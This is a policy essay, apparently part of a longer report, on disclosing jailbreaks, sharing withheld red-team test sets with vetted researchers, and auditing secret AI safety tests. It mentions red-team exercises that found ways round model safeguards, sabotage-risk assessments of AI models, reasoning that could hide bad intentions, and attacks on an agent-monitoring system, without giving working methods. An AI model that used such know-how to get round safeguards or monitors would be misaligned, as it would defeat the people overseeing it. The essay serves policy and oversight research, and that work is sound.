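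After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
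- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines the jailbreak's level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however broad or easy to use it is.

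The capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's account, the capability gain in Amazon's finding was also close to zero, which would probably put it at CJS-0. An official who knew of even one useful thing that Fable 5 could do and the other models could not would have assigned it a different level. The framework identifies the comparison that matters, but one party to the dispute led the drafting, and outsiders still can't repeat the comparison without the material.

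A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, while one that is already public gets full marks. This is sensible as a measure of immediate danger, but if a company fixes the highest-scoring jailbreaks first, a researcher who keeps quiet may wait longer for a fix than one who posts the same jailbreak on X.

CNAS proposes that the government do the grading. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models, rate its severity and authorise publication. CNAS's scale is similar to Anthropic's but also considers whether a jailbreak works only for a single message or throughout a long task. Government testers, who don't sell any of the models involved, could have checked Anthropic's comparison. But they would not always be neutral, because the government was the other party to the Fable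 5 dispute.

### Proposals for a limited embargo

Anthropic also opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It pays nothing, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as much more open than the biological bounties. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. They attribute the difference to outside pressure after the suspension, reasoning that jailbreaks that help with biological weapons are no less serious. Another possible explanation is that a company can be more open about cyberattacks because potential victims can use the information to repair their systems.

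Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now. Bounties should run all year and cover more kinds of harm. Developers should publish their severity rubrics, ideally with a right of appeal to an independent expert. They should also regularly share jailbreaks and defences with one another, which members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed to do.

The fourth change is to the NDAs, which would require researchers to keep full prompts and harmful responses secret but let them describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. This would let the public learn that a jailbreak existed and how long the company took to fix it, but would not allow direct reproduction.

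In the longer term, the two authors propose an independent clearinghouse. It would work roughly as follows:

1. It checks who the researcher is and accepts the report.
2. It grades the jailbreak on a common scale, with outside specialists checking dangerous responses.
3. It tells every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and starts an embargo.
4. When the embargo ends, it helps the researcher to publish and pays a reward funded by the developers.
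5. It publishes the number and severity of jailbreaks for each model and the time taken to fix them.

The clearinghouse could rerun a jailbreak on the public's behalf and confirm that the fix worked, which neither a finder bound by an NDA nor a reader of a company's announcement can do. However, it would depend on developers for money and hold a collection of working jailbreaks that many people would like to steal.

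A small part of this system exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. Researchers no longer need a contact at each company to start that process. The tool is at an early stage and can't make a developer reply, admit that a jailbreak is serious or fix it.

### The unpublished NIST exercise

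Governments can withhold jailbreaks for their own reasons. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises an investigation by WIRED magazine into an October 2024 exercise. NIST, the US standards institute, organised the exercise with the AI safety company Humane Intelligence under the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Over two days at a security conference in Virginia, about 40 researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways round their safeguards.

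The organisers completed a report, but NIST did not publish it. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that opposition to work on diversity was a reason. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too, which suggests that the change of government was not the only obstacle. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the political explanation rests on anonymous sources.

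NIST did publish a report on ARIA in November 2025. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot test of seven applications from five organisations. The test used three scenarios, called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder, and included red teaming. This is probably not the missing report, although both came from the same programme. Its summary mentions neither the conference nor the 139 findings, and its scenarios don't resemble the October exercise, in which teams tested for disinformation, leaks of private data and other misuse.

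Security was a possible reason for withholding some of the findings. Llama is an open-weight model, so attackers could have kept using a published jailbreak against existing copies. But company representatives attended the exercise, so the developers had a chance to start on fixes. The participants also reported that some categories in NIST's own risk framework were too vague to use. Publishing that criticism would have helped other testers without endangering anyone.

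### Testing whether security is the motive

Outsiders can ask whether a company's or agency's rules make sense as security measures, even though they cannot see its motives. One test is whether secrecy ends after a fix or on a set date. Another is whether the jailbreak's finders may tell governments and other developers whose systems have the same weakness. The table compares the arrangements above on both tests.

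| Arrangement | When secrecy ends | Whom the finder may tell |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological bounty | When Anthropic consents, even after a fix | Nobody outside the programme without consent |
| OpenAI's biological bounty, April 2026 terms | No end date given | No exceptions given |
| Anthropic's cyber channel for Fable 5 | At a time agreed with Anthropic | Other affected developers |
| Anthropic's ordinary security bounty | When Anthropic confirms in writing | Other organisations with similar flaws |
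| CERT/CC | After fixes, with a public advisory | Affected companies, through the centre |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal | After a fix or a set period, except for prompts and harmful responses | Governments and other affected developers |

The biological bounties do badly on both tests. Keeping a prompt secret permanently can be a reasonable precaution, particularly if it might help attackers find a new one, but permanently hiding that someone found a jailbreak mainly protects the company's reputation. A ban on warning another developer is even harder to defend, because it leaves that developer's users exposed to a weakness the first company already knows about.

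Failing these tests doesn't prove bad faith. A company's lawyers may have copied a standard contract, or may fear that any exception would lead to a leak. The company could show it had such a reason by consenting promptly when researchers ask. The tests also can't distinguish a reputational motive from a political or legal one. NIST had no product to protect, but its silence about the exercise would fail the first test, as Anthropic's NDA does.

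Setting a publication date in advance creates a problem if the developer hasn't fixed the jailbreak by then. Software researchers often publish anyway, to put pressure on the company. But if a jailbreak gives real help with a biological weapon, publishing the prompt on schedule could do far more harm than delaying it. The finder could instead publish that the jailbreak still works and how severe it is, but keep the method secret. Even this helps attackers know where to look, so the finder should leave out any detail that narrows the search.

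The third test is whether the company publishes summary figures, such as how many reports it received, how many it considered serious and how long the fixes took. These figures barely help attackers once the fixes are in place.

The number of serious jailbreaks a developer announces depends on how the reports were graded. Suppose a developer receives 60 reports and announces that only two were serious. Outside experts then regrade a random 20 of the other 58 and consider five of them serious. The true number is then at least seven, including the developer's two, and about 16 if the other 38 reports resemble the sample. The experts would need to read the prompts and responses to regrade the reports, but they could publish the corrected total without revealing any of them.

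## Giving withheld test sets to vetted researchers

Outside experts can regrade jailbreak reports only if someone gives them the prompts and responses. Controlled access means giving withheld material only to applicants whom the holder has vetted and who accept conditions on its use. This is still rare for jailbreak material, but medical researchers have shared patient data this way for years. In 2025, a Microsoft-led team adapted the method to a study of how AI could help someone obtain a toxin.

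### How an application works

Suppose a lecturer doubts the bookshop's 9% and wants to read the 200 adversarial prompts behind it. If the prompts were medical data, her university might have to apply with her. Under the agreement that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) uses for a collection of eye disease data, an official signs for the institution, and the approved users include its IT director as well as the researchers. According to FaceBase, an archive of data on the face, NIH rules require the person leading a request to be a permanent employee, at the level of a professor or senior researcher, who can take responsibility for the rest of the team. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers can't make the request themselves.

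These rules make someone with a job and a reputation to lose responsible for the data. They would also shut out people who find jailbreaks on their own and have no employer to sign for them.

The holder then checks the applicant's identity and purpose. At ImmPort, an archive of immunology data, applicants for restricted studies prove their identity to a set standard, federal employees review the request, and applicants sign a data use agreement before downloading anything. At FITBIR, an archive of brain injury data, a committee takes about ten working days to approve a request, and approval lasts a year (FITBIR, *Access Data*).

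How much access an applicant needs depends on their purpose. For example, the lecturer could regrade the chatbot's responses without the code that generated the prompts. *Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis* (Marcotte, Rush and Ogden-Schuette, 2023) describes seven levels of access, each with more requirements than the one before, because a choice between public and restricted no longer fits the range of risks.

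A user agreement sets out what researchers may do with the test set. NIHR BioResource's *Data Access Application* (2023), a British agreement for health data, forbids users to download or copy the data without written permission but lets them take away aggregate results. An agreement for jailbreak prompts would also have to forbid training models on them, trying them on systems outside the study, and passing on reworded versions, which might work as well as the originals.

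The agreement should also give the lecturer the right to publish the attack success rate she measures, the judge's mistakes and any criticism of the test. If the bookshop could veto her findings, only reassuring checks would appear. The bookshop could ask to see her draft and remove working prompts within, say, 30 days, but it should have no power over her conclusions.

### Microsoft's redesigned proteins

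Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, reported that open-source AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening did not reliably detect them. The researchers developed patches that greatly improved detection, and told DNA companies about the weakness and the patches more than a year before the paper came out.

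The team still had to decide how much to publish. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, some experts they consulted wanted full transparency so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint. The team left the most sensitive details out of the manuscript, and *Science*'s peer reviewers asked for some of them. *Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals* (2025) explains that the journal normally requires authors to make all their data and code public, with exceptions for security and privacy.

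Microsoft responded by handing the disputed material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that would decide who could see it. *Science* accepted this. Microsoft believes no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

In a Microsoft podcast, Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, one of the paper's authors, describes three tiers of withheld material:

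1. The redesigned protein sequences.
2. The sequences with a record of whether the screening caught each one.
3. The code that produced and tested them.

A jailbreak set can be divided into three tiers: prompts, prompts with verdicts, and attack code. Each tier could save an attacker more work than the one before. A list of verdicts is nearly harmless by itself, but an attacker who also has the prompts knows which ones to use.

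Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Alexanian says the process is meant to identify reasons for refusing people rather than make everyone earn admission. Applicants who don't belong to a recognised institution can explain why. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Rejected applicants receive a list of reasons and can reply.

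Under the arrangement, IBBIS can release material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

Few testers could afford to run their own system for vetting researchers and giving them access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiered access for the tools themselves, but *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) questions whether academic laboratories could bear the upkeep costs. A shared archive would make more sense for jailbreak sets, most of which come from small teams.

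Controlled access made the Microsoft paper more open than it would otherwise have been. Alexanian says that the team restored a lot of information between the December 2024 preprint and the final version. For each item, they asked whether publishing it would give a wrongdoer anything beyond what public tools already offered.

But the process was slow. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft says that the main screening companies patched the weakness within a week or two and that the team wrote the paper within a month. The team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding how to release it. Many jailbreaks would be obsolete by then, so testers need to set up an access system before they have a test set to share.

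It is also hard to tell how well the scheme serves outsiders, because IBBIS does not appear to have published how many requests it has received or approved. At least one later paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), reused sequences from the original study, and its own supplementary data is also under IBBIS's control. However, at least seven of its 13 authors, including Alexanian, had worked on the original. An independent team obtaining the data and trying to prove the original study wrong would be much better evidence that the scheme serves outsiders.

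### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two research teams that had made the deadly H5N1 bird flu virus spread between ferrets wanted to publish their methods. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that eight members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, received the manuscripts by courier with orders to destroy them after review. The rest of the board soon joined the deliberations, which lasted five and a half weeks. The board then recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. It had never made such a recommendation before, according to NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*.

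Scientists who monitor flu could have used those details, so the government said it was working on a way to give them secure access, as a National Academies timeline records. *Nature* and *Science*, which had planned to publish the papers, agreed in principle to the cuts, provided the government set up such a system, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

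The government had no such system ready. In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization concluded that nobody could create one in time and recommended full publication. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the board made the same recommendation on 30 March, after reading revised manuscripts. Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* reports that the government agreed three weeks later.

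The lack of an access system was only one reason for the reversal. NSABB (2012) cited new evidence that knowing specific mutations could improve surveillance, and the importance of free sharing to international cooperation on flu. But the board still wanted the government to develop a controlled-access system quickly, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that the board's recommendations had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript".

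The board took only weeks to recommend withholding the details, but nobody could arrange to share them that quickly. A tester who promises to share a jailbreak set with vetted researchers "in due course" may run into the same delay. Jailbreaks should be easier to share, though. The flu details were potentially useful to laboratories all over the world, whereas relatively few people need to read a particular jailbreak set, and its prompts will probably stop working as developers replace their models.

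### How people share jailbreak data now

Many researchers don't restrict access at all. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generated 7,162 adversarial prompts. The 820 strongest succeeded between 44% and 84% of the time on eight large models from 2024. The team said it would release the datasets publicly "in the near future". Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, published the code for training one AI model to attack another, along with the defences it was meant to improve.

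Other researchers use a click-through agreement. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI datasets, lets the owner of a dataset require visitors to share their contact details and accept terms of use. The owner can review each request or let the site admit everyone who accepts. Automatic admission gives the owner a list of names but keeps almost nobody out, and some of the names may be false. It may deter a careful academic from misusing the prompts, but it won't stop a criminal, who can sign up with a spare email address.

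MLCommons goes further and approves each request for AILuminate's practice set. Its threat of a permanent ban deters only companies that want a good safety grade, not criminals, so the arrangement suits a test that mainly needs protection from contamination.

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, including jailbreaks. Unlike the public collections, this arrangement lets a company that finds an attack on its own model warn its competitors without telling the public.

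Exchanging jailbreaks among Forum members is useful for fixing weaknesses but much less so for checking safety claims. Independent academics can't join, and members have little reason to publicise one another's failures when their own might be publicised next. The Forum does not appear to publish how many jailbreaks its members exchange or how quickly they act on them.

Amazon and Anthropic are both members of the Forum, yet the dispute over Fable 5 still reached the US government, and outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description of Amazon's report. The Forum is also a poor place to send a test set that its owner wants to reuse, because the recipients are the companies most able to train on it.

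### Leaks and the number of readers

A jailbreak set is a small text file, and one careless or dishonest reader can make it public forever. Admitting more readers increases this risk but also the chance that someone will notice a mistake in the test. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of leaking the set in a year and a 10% chance of spotting a particular error. With n independent readers, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99^n, and the chance that someone finds the error is 1 − 0.9^n.

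| Readers | Chance of a leak within a year | Chance that someone finds the error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |

Going from five readers to 20 more than doubles the chance of finding the error. Adding another 30 readers raises that chance by only 12 percentage points and more than doubles the chance of a leak. On these invented numbers, a tester would probably want about 20 readers for prompts that produce fraudulent emails, and fewer for prompts that give real help with a weapon.

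Real readers are not independent of one another. If the gatekeeper picks all 20 readers from three friendly laboratories, they will tend to miss the same things, so a smaller group with more varied training might do better. Having many readers doesn't guarantee a correction either. Anyone could read the adversarial poetry paper, but its two contradictory figures for the effect of verse both remained after it was revised.

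Testers can reduce the risk of leaks by not letting readers download the test set. SOMAR, the University of Michigan's archive of social media data, makes its most sensitive datasets available only in a secure online workspace. If a tester gave 50 readers access for one month instead of a year, and the risk was proportional to time, the chance of a leak would fall from 39% to about 4%. Shorter access lowers the risk this much only if readers can't keep a copy, and a workspace can't stop someone from photographing the screen. A reader who wants to rerun the prompts on a company's chatbot also has to send them to the company, which may log them.

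The tester could also mark each copy so that a leak can be traced. For example, the test set could include 20 decoy prompts, each in one of two wordings, with a different combination for every reader. This allows more than a million distinct copies. If someone published half of the file, about ten decoys would remain, and the chance that any of the other 49 readers' copies also matched would be only about 5%. The decoys shouldn't count towards the score, since even a small change of wording can affect whether a jailbreak works.

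Marking also has weaknesses, chiefly that tracing a leak doesn't undo it. Two readers who compared their copies could find and remove many of the decoys. And a marked copy identifies the person who received it, who may have had it stolen rather than leaked it.

There is little evidence on how well either remedy would work for jailbreaks. The medical archives' experience is only a rough guide, because criminals already trade jailbreaks, while few people would want to publish a stranger's brain scan. A tester should therefore plan for a leak by keeping a reserve test set and agreeing with developers how to warn them.

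Testers can also make a small group more useful by giving its members specific jobs. One reader might regrade the responses while another looks for requests that no policy forbids. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, a member of the Microsoft team, would like the team's study repeated every six months because the AI tools it used are already old. If different people repeated it each time, the number with access would grow gradually. The requests of *Science*'s peer reviewers led to the IBBIS scheme, which is modest evidence that a few readers can be effective. But the reviewers could influence whether the paper was published, unlike researchers who gain access afterwards.

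### Shutting out critics

Whoever controls access can refuse the people most likely to find fault, even without meaning to. A committee may trust applicants from famous universities more than an unknown researcher with a history of complaining.

IBBIS publishes its grounds for refusal, gives each rejected applicant its reasons and invites a reply. This is better than giving no explanation, but the reply goes to the organisation that made the decision. IBBIS also received its endowment from Microsoft, whose employees led the study, and one of the study's authors works for IBBIS. None of this shows that IBBIS has treated anyone unfairly, but a critic of the paper has to ask an interested party for the evidence. An appeal to someone outside both organisations would be more convincing.

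Access rules can also exclude researchers because of their nationality or lack of money. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports that in February 2026 more than 100 researchers endorsed access rules for the most dangerous biological data, in a proposal that also asked governments not to exclude scientists from poorer institutions and countries. A policy that NIH proposed in December 2025 would restrict access to some human data for requesters from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, according to The Transmitter, and neuroscientists have objected to it. If a jailbreak archive copied this rule, the developers of DeepSeek and Qwen, whose models are widely used and often appear in jailbreak tests, would be excluded and would learn of a weakness only if someone told them separately.

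Publishing the number of applications and refusals would help outsiders judge a gatekeeper, but an approval rate doesn't show who was refused. An archive that approves 45 of 50 applications could still have refused the only five people who had publicly criticised the test. The archive should therefore also publish its reasons for refusal in general terms, how long decisions took, and how many approved readers went on to report problems. If dozens of researchers have had access for years and none has published a criticism, either the test is excellent or the archive is choosing the wrong readers.

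For a published study, the journal could hear appeals. *Science* accepted the Microsoft paper on the understanding that legitimate researchers could get the data, so an applicant with a good case could complain to the editor. If the authors or IBBIS then refused to cooperate, the editor could attach a public warning to the paper. A company that reports its test results in a system card has no editor, so it would have to appoint an outside arbiter and agree in advance to accept the arbiter's decision.

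## Auditors who see the unredacted tests

A company that keeps its prompts secret could let an auditor read them and publish an opinion. Financial audits work similarly. Shareholders never see the invoices, but an accountant who has seen them signs a statement about the totals. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose the same arrangement for the leading AI developers. The lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of AI companies.

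### From the company's claim to the auditor's opinion

Suppose the bookshop asks an auditor to check its claim that its chatbot withstands 91% of attempts. The work could go like this:

1. The bookshop states the claim exactly: 18 failures in 200 attempts, on a named version of the chatbot, under a published rubric.
2. The auditor writes down what she will check and what would count against the claim.
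3. She reads the prompts and regrades the responses.
4. She reruns some of the prompts on the chatbot that customers use.
5. She compares the bookshop's full report with the version it plans to publish, and decides whether each cut is justified.
6. The bookshop points out factual errors in her draft, and she publishes her opinion along with any objections she rejected.

She writes the plan before she sees the results so that she can't adjust her standards to fit them.

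When she regrades, she should spend most of her time on the 182 responses that passed, because a company that wants a low failure rate benefits from every failure the judge missed. Suppose she reads all 18 failures and a random 60 of the passes. Two of the failures are harmless, and three of the 60 passes give away an ending. If the other passes are similar, the judge missed about nine failures in total, so the true count is about 25 and the ASR is 12.5%. With a sample this small, the judge could have missed from 3 to 22 failures, which puts the ASR between 9.5% and 19%. The bookshop's auditor could narrow this range by reading everything, but the poetry study produced about 60,000 responses, and an auditor of a test that size would have to sample.

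Reading the prompts also lets the auditor judge whether they measure the right thing. Business Standard reports that an Anthropic research paper from November 2026 criticises tests built on single prompts, since someone can spread a romance scam over a series of questions that each look harmless. The bookshop sent each of its prompts once. She might confirm the count of 18 and add that nobody has tested what happens when a customer asks five small questions instead of one large one.

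Auditors will find it much harder to tell whether anything is missing. If the bookshop really ran 260 prompts, of which 78 worked, and then deleted 60 of the successful ones, the published ASR would be 9% and the true one 30%. Regrading can't reveal this, because every remaining verdict could be correct. The auditor would have to compare the file with the chatbot's own logs, which might also show that the bookshop had tested several versions and reported the best. Brundage and colleagues suggest randomly sampling such logs and protecting employees who report concealment. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

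Someone who reads only the opinion has to trust that the auditor is competent, that she saw the whole test, that the bookshop didn't influence her wording and that the chatbot hasn't changed since. An opinion is therefore worth more if it lists what the auditor saw, how long she had, who paid her, who could edit the text and which version she tested.

### METR's judgement on Anthropic's redactions

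The clearest published case of an outsider judging redactions concerns a different kind of safety claim. In 2025, Anthropic assessed whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems.

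Anthropic gave METR both the full and redacted versions of its pilot sabotage risk report and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers how much Anthropic removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether anything it removed affected METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and covered details of training, differences between models and the state of internal research. Anthropic cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and METR accepted these reasons.

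Anthropic had also marked each cut where it occurred. METR confirmed this, so readers know that no text was removed without a mark. METR did ask for a summary of some redacted evidence on how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and Anthropic added one.

The review also led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. METR sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not rewarded the model for making its written reasoning look good, which matters because people read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. If METR had accepted the first answer, it would have endorsed a mistake that Anthropic didn't know about.

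METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model, and it is not allowed to publish the answers to its checklist. It was allowed to test those answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published. Its non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic review the text before publication. METR reports that Anthropic changed nothing, and that both sides understood the purpose of the review as catching leaks rather than approving conclusions.

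An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant, so at least 11 of the original 23 are gone. METR says Anthropic dealt with many of them, which is what an audit is for, but readers can't see which ones or how.

METR's reviews in 2026 partly solved this. METR (2026) published its reviews of both the February draft and the March version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how the two differ. It did the same for a report on whether Anthropic's models might automate AI research (METR, 2026). In reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, METR saw five passages that the public version leaves out and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

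An auditor of a secret jailbreak test would have a harder job than METR had in 2025. Most of what Anthropic redacted then made no difference to METR's opinion, so a reader could follow most of the argument without it. If a company withholds the prompts, responses and grading behind an attack success rate, the reader can't follow the argument at all and has to rely on the auditor's statement in place of the evidence.

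### How deep an audit goes

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the access an evaluator gets shapes the whole method. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit to state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much the auditor checked and how much she took on trust. The last column of the table applies their scheme to a secret jailbreak test.

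| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What could still be wrong with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | The company may have discarded bad results |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, details of all safeguards, staff in several departments | Discarded results may lie outside the sample |
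| AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | Everything, with continuous monitoring | The company may have tampered with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | The company may have found an unknown way to cheat |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own private prompts and largely trust the company's statements, so the audit is a conceptual replication with better access than the public has. AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the audited model is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 is too weak for a claim that rests on secret prompts, because the auditor could finish her work without checking the published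 percentage.

The January 2026 paper describes AAL-1 as achievable now and METR's 2025 review as one of the first examples. Three of its authors work at METR, and several others work for organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the field's growth. The paper predicted that AAL-2 would be practical by mid-2026 and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready during 2027 if large investments began soon. Its cost estimates are also very uncertain, as it acknowledges.

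### The evaluators' minimum conditions

Evaluators have started to set their own terms. Transluce's launch notice, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the Forum as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation. It bars payment that depends on the result, and evaluators disclose who they are, what they tested, the limits on their access, and any publication restrictions or conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues cite AEF-1 in support of letting evaluators choose their own methods instead of just confirming the company's.

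SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work and got four days, NPR reports. The standard led SecureBio to tell readers how little time it had, but didn't get it any more time.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. By contrast, METR's 2025 review took nearly ten weeks, but the models were already public by then, so it couldn't delay a launch or prevent a bad one.

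### Government institutes and embedded evaluators

Government institutes don't depend on fees from the companies they test. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has agreed its first best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators. The institute hopes the guidance will make different evaluations easier to compare. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya.

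But an institute still needs the company's cooperation to see anything private, and it may not control how the public hears its opinion. For example, readers had only Anthropic's account of what the US institute, CAISI, thought of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. An institute that wants its judgement to substitute for publishing the tests should publish that judgement itself, even if the text is only a page long.

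In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership that will embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture and give them access similar to an employee's. NPR describes it as the first of its kind and adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is interested in a similar arrangement.

An evaluator inside the company could watch a jailbreak test as it runs and see how many prompts the team discards, or whether it tries several versions of the model and publishes the best score. This would do more than any regrading to reveal omissions. But the evaluator might be reluctant to embarrass people she works with every day. Accounting firms have long had this problem, and financial regulators limit it with rules on how soon someone can move between an auditor and its client.

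Accenture does not appear to have published any findings yet. The closest results come from shorter visits. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, describes how a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, and METR published an account in October 2026. A METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in March, before either company promised embedded evaluators. These exercises tested safeguards against misbehaviour by AI agents, not against jailbreaks, but they show that outsiders can attack a private system for weeks and still publish something about it.

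### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the most direct rule on redactions. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety documents but lets them redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of information they redacted and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the unredacted text could become evidence against the developer.

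This rule is little help with a secret jailbreak set. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, not the tests behind them, so a developer that leaves out its prompts hasn't redacted anything and doesn't have to justify their absence. The law also doesn't require an outsider to compare the published text with the original. The developer has to say how far it used third-party evaluators, but it can comply by saying it used none.

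New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows broadly the same approach. Brundage and colleagues found that both state laws only partly cover deliberate misuse of AI, while the EU's code of practice covers it fully.

That code, published in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their riskiest models. They also publish a summary if the public needs information to assess or reduce the risks, but may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. A government body therefore holds the fuller version, as Brundage and colleagues recommend in some cases.

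The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. This is much closer to an audit of a secret test than anything in SB 53, because officials read actual prompts and responses. But five faultless samples are compatible with faults in about half of the test, by the same calculation that gave a limit of 17% for 20 faultless prompts. The AI Office would therefore need to ask for more samples.

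The code also commits its signatories to using independent external evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce.

Illinois' SB 315 goes further by providing for audits from 2028. NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law yet required third-party evaluations, which fits this timetable. The value of a compulsory audit will depend on what the auditor must examine, because she could confirm that a company had followed its own safety plan without regrading any responses.

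In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company that breaks the promise faces bad publicity but no penalty. The wording also leaves open whether the auditor would see any test prompts, so a review of policies and committees might satisfy it.

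### Who pays the auditor and controls access

An auditor who needs the company's money or permission has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues note that even a fixed fee doesn't remove this pressure, since the auditor may hope for more work next year. In other industries, a common rule of thumb is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. AI auditors would find this rule hard to follow because there are so few leading developers. A firm that audited all six signatories of the White House accord, and nobody else, would get about 17% of its fees from each if they paid equally.

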